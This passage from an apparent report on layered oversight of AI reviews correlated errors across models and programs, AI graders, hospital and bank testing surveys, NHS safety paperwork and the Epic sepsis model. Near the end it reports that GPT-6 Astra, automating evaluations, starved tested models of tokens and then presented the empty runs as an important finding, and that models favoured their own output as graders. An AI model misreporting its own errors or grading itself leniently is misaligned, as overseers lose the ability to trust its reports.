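Shared failures are easier to count in software, because researchers can run millions of tests. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran each one on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

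Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, but computers round numbers, so comparing cosines can give the wrong answer in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

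Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who promoted the use of several program versions, and three former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its programming methods were casual, its testing inadequate and its problem too small. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The critics had also counted identical faults, but independence concerns whether programs fail on the same inputs, and programs with different faults can do that. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt later analyzed 20 programs from another experiment and also rejected independence. Its result is particularly persuasive because one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged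 to the group. The experiments on both sides used students, so whether professionals would behave differently remains an open question.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined 23 models with five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

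Using several programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. Most of the improvement came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from the same model, combining them achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures.

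These experiments concern short programs with exact specifications, and a majority vote differs from a hospital's review of a vendor's tool. But they show that separate work can produce the same mistakes even when nobody copies or reduces their effort.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

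These models are now old, but a newer test found an even higher rate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote didn't show which one. Shared errors probably explain only part of the vote's lower score, because weaker models' votes also counted as much as stronger models' votes.

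It is hard to say how much of this agreement should count as excessive. Random guessing is a poor comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed data like Kim's with a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of AI models the correlation became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.

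But the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes. If every model has the same blind spot, the affected questions are counted as hard, and the method may find no excess correlation. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors appeared almost unrelated. A correlation emerged when the researchers added other companies' models, which gave a better estimate of which questions were hard in general. They couldn't determine whether the models in Kim's smaller dataset shared blind spots or had only failed on the same hard questions.

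The reason two models miss the same errors affects what a hospital should do about them, though not how many get through. If the notes confuse every model, a second model from another company may not help, and the hospital could do better by improving the notes or asking a person to check them. If the models share a mistake because they learned from similar data, a checker that works differently might catch it. For medicines, this could be ordinary software that compares two lists.

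Sometimes the models agree because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were exceptional, but if several models disagree with a clinician in the same way, somebody should probably recheck the clinician's answer.

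### When one model grades another

Hospitals and banks may use a second model to grade the first because people can't read every output. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. The grading model scored less accurate models too high because it accepted mistakes that it had also made. This inflation was often larger for models from the same company as the grader. The grader also scored more accurate models too low because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

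Suppose a tool answers 1,000 questions about patients' notes and gets 100 wrong. The grader gets 60 of those wrong too, as well as 20 that the tool answered correctly. If the tool and the grader give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, the grader accepts 36 of the tool's errors and rejects 20 correct answers. It therefore reports 84 errors, or 8.4%, which is close to the true rate of 10% even though the grader missed more than a third of the real errors.

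If one model did both jobs and always gave the same answer to the same question, it would report no errors. Real graders often have more help, such as the original notes and instructions about what to look for, so they may do much better.

A hospital can find out by asking clinicians to read a random sample of the answers the grader accepted. In the example, the grader accepted 916 answers, so a sample of 100 would contain about four errors on average. Reading only the rejected answers would reveal the grader's false alarms but none of the errors it missed.

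Choosing a grader from another company is a sensible start, but that grader may still make the same mistakes as the tool it checks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends that an audit measure how models' behavior is related, then test whether that relationship predicts actual failures. A hospital could run several candidate graders on the same local cases and pick the one that catches the most of the tool's serious errors without too many false alarms.

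### When many institutions use the same model

A customer who gets a bad decision from one institution can often try another, but that helps less if they all use the same model. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If every employer used the same model and job description, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would receive no interviews.

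The same thing could happen to loan applicants if many banks used one model to assess them. Some of this exclusion is appropriate, because some applicants are unsuitable for every job or can't repay any loan. Similar models also had advantages in the simulation. When each employer had only one vacancy, applicants who found work were more likely to get a job they preferred if all employers used the same model. Employers hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models were more alike than a random selection of models. More accurate models can therefore be worth using even if they are less diverse.

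Using more copies of a model adds little independent information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with ten AI agents that ran on the same model and made forecasts. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent forecasters is:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

*N* is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was about 0.68, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones. At the same correlation, 100 agents would be worth only about 1.5.

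Models from different companies can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast look wrong in the same direction.

Hospitals that share a model should differ from one another more than copies of a forecasting agent do, since they have different patients, notes and staff. Reports from ten hospitals could therefore be very informative about how a tool fits into different workflows. They would be weaker evidence that the model has no hidden fault, particularly if all ten hospitals had used the same second model to grade its drafts.

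### An experiment with planted faults

Researchers could test the two layers of oversight by planting known faults in a copy of a discharge-summary tool. They might make it leave out stopped medicines that appear only in nursing notes, misread one hospital's abbreviations, or copy an old dose from a pasted record. Running the tool on past patient records would put no patient at risk. The vendor's testers would examine it first, with the developer's help, and then hospital review teams would examine it. Neither side would know what the faults were.

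The researchers would randomly assign each hospital team to one of four groups:

| Group | What the team receives before testing | What the team expects afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The tool and its intended use | No individual feedback |
| Informed | Also the vendor's list of test cases, without results | No individual feedback |
| Primed | Also the vendor's results | No individual feedback |
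| Primed and accountable | The same as the primed group | Feedback on the faults that the team missed |

Results from the informed group would show whether a list of test cases helps a team find what the vendor left out or narrows the team's idea of what might go wrong. Comparing the two primed groups would show whether feedback prevents loafing between organizations, as it did between individuals in Cymek's experiments.

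A fifth group could review only the vendor's documents. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes how technical testing of a facial-emotion system revealed reliability problems that a check of the documents alone could have missed. That case involved one system, and the same researchers tested it and checked its documents, so a randomized comparison would be more informative.

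For each fault, the researchers would record whether the vendor missed it, which hospital teams missed it, and how much harm it could do. This would show how often the vendor and the hospital teams miss the same faults. Some teams should receive a copy with no planted faults, to measure false alarms and discourage teams from assuming that there is a fault to find.

Suppose independent teams find 60% of the faults and primed teams find 45%, the same 25% reduction that Cymek found. If teams' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 17 teams in each group would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would need 68 teams, which is probably too many for one hospital system but manageable for a national network. The copies without planted faults would need extra teams.

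It would be harder to test whether developers check less when they expect hospitals to check more. Researchers could tell half of the vendor's testers that hospitals will examine the tool thoroughly and the other half that hospitals will use it as delivered, then compare how many faults each half finds. This would measure the effort of individual testers, but how many testers a company employs probably matters more, and researchers can't easily randomize that.

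## Surveys and audits of deploying institutions

Institutions that deploy AI can catch developers' mistakes by checking the tools themselves, but how much they check varies. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report testing at least some of it on their own patients. In England, health service organizations have no safety assessment, either their own or the developer's, for about 70% of the digital tools they use. Most UK financial firms rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances about the AI they buy.

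### How many US hospitals test their predictive AI

The most detailed US figures come from the American Hospital Association, which surveys hospitals about their information technology. In 2024 it sent the survey to hospital chief executives and asked that the person who knew most about the hospital's technology complete it. About 51% of nonfederal general hospitals replied, and 1,587 of those used predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis.

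The association asked these hospitals what share of their predictive models they had evaluated on their own data.

| Type of check | At least a few models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

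A hospital that had tested one model out of thirty would count towards the 82%, so the figures for all or most models are more informative. They rose much faster in 2024, which suggests that hospitals already doing some testing extended it to more of their models.

The choice of threshold also explains why published figures from the same survey seem to disagree. In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues reported that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them locally for accuracy in 2023, and 44% for bias. Those figures are far below the 80% and 73% in the table but close to the results for all or most models, so they probably count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used that stricter definition and reported 62.6% and 45% for the same year. The remaining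 differences probably come from how each team selected and weighted the hospitals. Comparing Nong's 61% with the 82% for 2024 would suggest that accuracy testing rose by 21 percentage points, when the like-for-like rise was about eight.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias. The totals appear to include these replies, in which case only about 3% of hospitals reported testing none of their models for accuracy. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. These hospitals would not know whom to ask for test results. The size of the increase may partly reflect a change in the questionnaire, or a big hospital chain giving the same reply for every site.

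About 66% of hospitals said a dedicated committee for predictive models was responsible for evaluation, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. 74% named more than one group, and a quarter named four. The groups may divide the work sensibly, with a committee approving each tool and a department head watching it afterwards, or each may expect another to do the testing. The survey form listed only people and groups inside the hospital or its health system, so a hospital that left evaluation to the developer or vendor could not report that.

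The hospitals reported these rates themselves, and nobody audited them. The association asked whether an evaluation had taken place, not how many patients it covered or what it found. The true rates may also be lower, because the hospitals that didn't reply tended to be smaller and more rural, and were less likely to belong to a health system. Researchers adjust for this by giving extra weight to similar hospitals that did reply, but the weighting can't correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because they had no testing to report.

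### Which hospitals have the means to test

Belonging to a health system (a group of hospitals under common ownership or management) makes a large difference. The table gives the 2024 results by type of hospital. The last three columns cover only hospitals that used predictive AI, and count those that checked all or most of their models.

| Kind of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests accuracy | Tests for bias | Monitors after launch |
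|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a health system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Customer of the leading record vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another record vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |

The gap in accuracy testing between hospitals that belong to a health system and independent hospitals is growing. In one year, the share of hospitals testing accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Size seems to matter less, since 65% of small hospitals tested accuracy, compared with 74% of large ones. A small hospital in a system can use the system's data scientists and review committee, but an independent hospital of the same size has to find its own.

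Money probably also affects whether hospitals test models locally. Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at hospitals that developed their own models. Hospitals that develop models already employ people who can test purchased ones too. The high rates at for-profit hospitals fit this pattern, but many of these hospitals belong to large chains, so a few head offices may account for much of the result.

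Independent hospitals that use predictive AI are less likely than system members to test it for accuracy, but they are also much less likely to use it. About 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, and 59% of those did not test all or most of it for accuracy, which amounts to about 22% of all independent hospitals. The figure for system members was about 21%. Because system members make up about 69% of hospitals, they account for roughly two-thirds of the hospitals with this gap in testing. Independent hospitals may need more help to start testing, but a program that helped only them would miss most of the hospitals with the gap.

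### Generative AI arrives with the record software

The same survey covered hospitals' use of language models built into their record software. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals were using one in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to do so within a year.

Hospitals' adoption of generative AI was strongly linked to their choice of record vendor. Almost half of Epic's customers already used it, compared with 16% of Oracle's. After allowing for other differences between hospitals, Epic's customers were 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle's to be using it or planning to within a year. By comparison, an operating margin in the top fifth added about five points. Many hospitals seem to get generative AI because their vendor offers it, whether or not they have the staff to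 check it.

Everson and colleagues also counted how many of the three checks (accuracy, bias and post-launch) each of these hospitals applied to most or all of its predictive models.

| Checks applied to most or all predictive models | Share of hospitals with predictive models | Of these, share already using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| One | 9.7% | 61.1% |
| Two | 11.0% | 55.0% |
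| All three | 46.7% | 40.2% |

Hospitals tend to do all of the checks or none of them. If the three checks were unrelated, about 18% of hospitals would do all three and 8% would do none. The actual figures suggest that a hospital either has a working evaluation program or largely lacks one, so a missing bias test is often a sign that other checks are missing too.

Everson and colleagues conclude that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to adopt generative AI early. This holds when hospitals that did one check are compared with those that did all three, even after adjustment for other characteristics, but hospitals with no consistent checks were the least likely to have adopted. The researchers suggest that the most careful hospitals had the technical ability to adopt but were waiting for better evidence. Hospitals with no consistent checks may have lacked the money or staff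 for either evaluation or adoption.

The table also gives a rough idea of how well prepared the early adopters were. Of the hospitals that used both kinds of AI, 47% consistently applied all three checks to their predictive models, and about 23% applied none of them consistently. So just over half had started using generative AI without consistently applying all three checks to the older, simpler technology.

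The hospitals did not report whether they tested the generative tools themselves, so these figures can't show how many would notice a medicine missing from a draft discharge summary. The rate is probably lower than for predictive models, because somebody has to read the drafts to find omissions. The survey also ended in September 2024, and many more hospitals have presumably adopted these tools since.

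### Safety paperwork in England

England offers a more direct test of the two layers because its rules call for a safety case from both the manufacturer and the deployer. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organizations. These were hospital and ambulance trusts, which provide care, and integrated care boards, which plan local services. The researchers asked how many digital tools each organization used and how many had the two safety cases.

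Public bodies have a legal duty to answer such requests, and 204 of the 239 replied, a much higher rate than in the US hospital survey. Of those, 178 gave figures, covering 14,747 deployments. A product that 50 hospitals use counts as 50 deployments, since each hospital has to assess its own use.

| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% |
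| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because each is a percentage of the organizations that answered that question, and some organizations skipped some questions.

Deploying organizations seldom write a safety case to make up for a missing one from the manufacturer. They had written their own for about two-thirds of the deployments where they held the manufacturer's, but for only about 6% of those where the manufacturer's was missing. If the two were unrelated, roughly 6% of deployments would have both safety cases and 58% would have neither.

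Some of this overlap is expected, because a hospital normally bases its safety case on the manufacturer's. An organization with poor records would also fail to find either document. Even so, local review is rarest for the tools whose makers have supplied no evidence, where it would be most useful. For the 8.7% of deployments with only the manufacturer's safety case, nobody has documented whether the safeguards it assumes exist on the wards.

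The share of tools with both safety cases varied widely between organizations, with a median of 25.6%. Thirteen organizations had both for every tool, while 16 had none. The largest trust with a complete set used 50 tools, so full compliance is possible for a fairly large organization.

Some of the variation comes from how organizations counted. Hospital trusts reported between three and 1,115 tools, and one organization thought the rules covered only its five core record systems. A trust that keeps a thorough inventory may therefore rank lower on compliance than one that lists only its best-documented systems.

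Integrated care boards held the manufacturer's safety case for about 75% of their tools, compared with 25% at hospital trusts. The boards typically used only three tools, so asking each supplier for its documents would have been a small job. This suggests manufacturers can often provide a safety case when asked, although the boards may have been buying different kinds of products.

The study covers all digital health tools in English hospitals and doesn't count AI separately, so its finding that 70% have no safety paperwork can't be applied to AI alone. A new AI tool may attract more scrutiny than an old booking system, but it has to go through the same purchasing process, and the same safety officers have to assess it.

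### Why the assessments don't happen

Several organizations explained their figures in their replies to Oskrochi and colleagues. One did not ask for the manufacturer's safety case when it bought software, because "suppliers should provide this by default", and it did not record whether they had. Another did not begin its safety process until 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. A third had asked some suppliers for documents and found that none existed.

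Older software is a large part of the backlog. Digital Health News' *NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk* (2025) reports that a council of NHS clinical safety officers expected many trusts to have used systems for years without ever asking the manufacturer for its part of the work.

In a follow-up paper in August 2026, the researchers identified four causes, according to BMJ Group, which publishes the journal: poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective assessment processes, and treating the safety officer's job as an extra duty for someone with another role. They used short written replies rather than interviews, so they could not ask people to explain or expand on their answers.

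The follow-up reports 14,848 tools, 101 more than the original study, and 211 responding organizations instead of 204. Seven late replies probably explain the differences, and the proportions hardly changed.

EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* reports that the responding organizations had the equivalent of only 1.1 full-time safety officers on average. Hospital trusts averaged 1.3 and integrated care boards 0.4. These figures probably overstate the time available, because many officers have other duties. Eleven organizations had given the role to a senior leader such as the chief nurse, who may have the authority to stop a deployment but little time to examine it.

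The average trust in the original study used about 107 tools. At 220 working days a year per full-time officer, 1.3 officers would have less than three days a year for each tool. In that time they have to write or revise the safety case, assess updates and investigate incidents. A tool built on a frontier model could easily need more time, since its vendor might change the model several times a year. The officers may also have had little preparation, as Oskrochi and colleagues put their usual training at nine to 12 hours.

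Ben Jeeves, who chairs the safety officers' council, expects the gap to remain unless the number of officers grows with the number of tools, according to Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. But hiring more officers may not be enough while nobody checks their employers' compliance. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that NHS bodies are still only required to "have regard to" the present standards. Newer legislation allows a stricter duty to comply, and future versions of the standards will probably use it. Manufacturers, health organizations and safety officers in NHS England's focus groups consistently said the current means of securing compliance were insufficient.

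### Is a tool without paperwork dangerous?

Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, argues that people have read too much into the English figures. In Pavard's view, staff know the risks of many older systems from long experience, so writing safety cases for them now might be mere bureaucracy. Many manufacturers may also have met their obligations, while hospitals may never have requested the documents or may not have kept them. Pavard adds that no published evidence shows that more safety officers improve patients' outcomes, and that clinicians who do this work have less time for patients.

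Oskrochi and colleagues reply to the argument about older systems by pointing out that faults can stay hidden for years. A fault in England's breast-screening system went undiscovered from 2009 to 2018. They also note that health staff often work around software problems without reporting them, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety.

Both sides have commercial interests. Two of the study's researchers work for or own a consultancy that sells clinical safety services, and Pavard's firm sells them too. The NHS organizations supplied the figures, so these interests are more likely to affect how people interpret the figures than the figures themselves.

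Pavard is right that the 70% figure does not measure danger. The researchers had no data on harm and did not read the existing safety cases. They acknowledge that some safety cases are lightly edited templates or copies from another hospital, so a complete file may reveal little about how carefully anyone considered the risks. An excellent tool may also lack a file.

The argument is much weaker for new AI tools, which have no long record of trouble-free use. It also matters whether the hospital itself has the manufacturer's document, because it can't provide safeguards it doesn't know about.

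Researchers could settle part of the dispute by taking a random sample of tools without paperwork and asking the manufacturers for their safety cases. This would show how often a safety case exists but never reached the hospital. Safety officers could then assess the same tools on the wards and count the serious hazards that nobody had controlled. Oskrochi and colleagues also propose a central database of manufacturers' safety cases, preferably public, and a way for hospitals to share their own assessments. Pavard also wants hospitals to share assessments so that they don't each repeat the same work. Sharing would save time on hazards that are the same everywhere, but each hospital would still have to check its own staffing, records and workflow.

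### What UK financial firms know about the AI they buy

Banks have more experience checking models than hospitals do, but many report a limited understanding of the AI they use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results of a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Only 34% said they completely understood their AI, while 46% said they partly understood it. The firms said this was largely because they understood suppliers' models less well than their own. A third of their uses of AI came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022.

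Large firms have more staff to check their AI, but they also use it for more things. The median large UK bank had 39 uses of AI and the median large international bank had 49, compared with a median of nine across all firms. Most firms named at least three people or bodies as accountable for AI. As with the hospitals, it is hard to tell from this whether the firms had divided the work clearly.

In October, the two regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that 86% of firms had adopted AI by then. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers' AI was present in 53% of the systems that firms considered most important.

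Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances that the systems were safe or secure. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a *Financial Times* article. If both percentages refer to the same firms, at most 19% could have had a deep understanding without relying mainly on those assurances.

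The earlier survey's 34% figure for understanding covers all of a firm's AI, including models it built itself, while the later survey's 24% covers only third-party systems, so the two figures do not show that understanding fell. The increase in outside supply is probably real, because in 2024 suppliers provided about a third of the most important uses as well as a third of all uses. But the regulators may have worded the questions differently, and only about 100 firms completed the whole 2026 survey.

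Relying on a supplier is sometimes reasonable. A bank can't inspect a cloud company's data centers every month, and an outside auditor's report may be better evidence on security than anything the bank could gather itself. But if the bank also relies on the supplier's claims about whether the model gives correct answers, it adds no check of its own.

Many firms also depend on the same few suppliers. Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. In the 2024 survey, the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those named, up from 18% two years earlier. If one of these companies gives a mistaken assurance, dozens of banks could accept it at once and still have a completed supplier review on file.

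## Tests of supplied models on local data

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and patients are more likely to survive it if treated early. Epic's record software includes a tool that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic was both the developer and the vendor, having developed the formula itself using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The software updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and the hospital chose the score at which staff received an alert. More than half of US hospitals use the tool, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, reported that the tool performed much worse on their patients than Epic's figures suggested.

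### What Michigan found

Epic and Michigan both measured the model by its *AUC* (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Michigan's figure was 0.63, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

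The AUC summarizes a model's performance across every possible alert threshold, but a hospital has to choose one. The table shows Michigan's results for 38,455 hospital stays at a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 real cases, a *sensitivity* of 33%. The *alert burden* is the work that alerts create for staff. The model flagged 18% of all patients, and about seven in eight of those alerts were false. Many of the correct alerts came too late to help because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of them were for patients who had not received antibiotics promptly.

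### Why Epic's figures looked better

Epic and Michigan used different criteria for who had sepsis and when it began. Epic used billing codes, which staff assign for payment, usually after the patient has left. Michigan used clinical signs in the record. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes were an imprecise definition of sepsis and not the one that matters to patients.

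A sepsis warning is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis. In 2024, another Michigan team tested the model on about 77,000 patients. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The scores may therefore have reflected signs that doctors were already worried.

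Epic replied that the tool was meant to find patients whose sepsis is hard to recognize, and that the researchers had not tuned it as a hospital would before using it. With a higher threshold, the tool would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a different threshold can't explain the gap between 0.63 and 0.76.

Epic's figures could still have been right for some hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the first version of the model found AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, and large academic hospitals tend to have all three.

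Local testing found a problem that Epic, the developer, had missed, though it was a questionable definition and not a programming error. Epic could have tested many more patients against billing codes without discovering it.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it learns from each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Both changes address the criticisms of the first version, whether or not the Michigan study prompted them.

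*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, well above Michigan's figure for the old version. But most alerts were still false, the alert burden was high, and performance varied a lot between institutions. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

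A model can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alerts, because most patients don't have sepsis. If 50 of 1,000 patients have it, a model that detects 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 15% of the other patients would produce 40 correct alerts and about 143 false ones.

The results also depend on what researchers count. They can take the highest score from each patient's stay, or they can judge every score by what happened in the next few hours. At Michigan, staff who assessed each patient once, at the first alert, would have had to assess eight patients to find one who developed sepsis at some point. If they had responded to every alert, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis within the next four hours. A hospital should ask which method a vendor used.

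Training the model locally has probably improved it, but each hospital now has a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work well at another.

### Language models in daily use

Language models are harder to test than a sepsis score, partly because staff may use a general-purpose tool for things that nobody tested. Stanford built its own system, ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's whole record. Clinicians held about 23,000 sessions in the first three months after launch. Stanford's team reported in 2026 that benchmarks were not enough to monitor such open-ended use, so it had to develop new methods. Summaries were the most common request, and the team estimated that the average summary contained 0.73 invented statements and 1.6 other inaccuracies. A developer would struggle to produce these figures,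 because they depend on what Stanford's clinicians ask and what its records contain.

Local tests can also reveal differences between seemingly similar products. *Ambient documentation tools* listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In a 2025 trial at UCLA, researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's tool, a tool from the company Nabla, or neither. Nabla's tool reduced the time doctors spent on each note by 9.5% compared with doctors who had neither tool. Microsoft's reduced it by 1.7%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of their visits, and reported that both occasionally made clinically significant mistakes. Another hospital might get the opposite result, particularly with newer versions.

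### Similar benchmark scores, different results at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides a recent example from outside medicine of the gap between general and local tests. It tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

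In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, so the index would have given a company little basis for choosing between them. On Epoch's own tasks, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met the employee standard.

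One reason to test a supplied model on local data is that an overall score can hide differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares the previous OpenAI and Anthropic models, which scored 166 and 164 on the index. OpenAI's model led overall because of its mathematics, while Anthropic's was ahead in software engineering. A bank that wants help with old code should care more about the software engineering result.

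Some mistakes are also easy to miss in an automatically graded test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported this as an important finding about those models. A person who knows the work would probably notice the mistake, but a second model might not. In the November tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model judge whether its drafts are as good as a doctor's.

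Epoch's results show that two of the best models available can score nearly the same on benchmarks but perform very differently on an organization's own work. Epoch is one small organization, though, and its tasks are nothing like a hospital's or a bank's, so the results don't show that Fable 5.2 writes better discharge summaries.

### When the model changes

In October, the previous versions of these two models each averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. If the October and November tasks are comparable, Anthropic's update brought a large improvement and OpenAI's brought almost none. An institution that tested both models in October would have had out-of-date results within weeks.

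Updates can also make a model worse at a particular job. In 2023, the computer scientists Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around its code. A person could delete these marks in seconds, but software that passed the code straight to another program would have stopped working.

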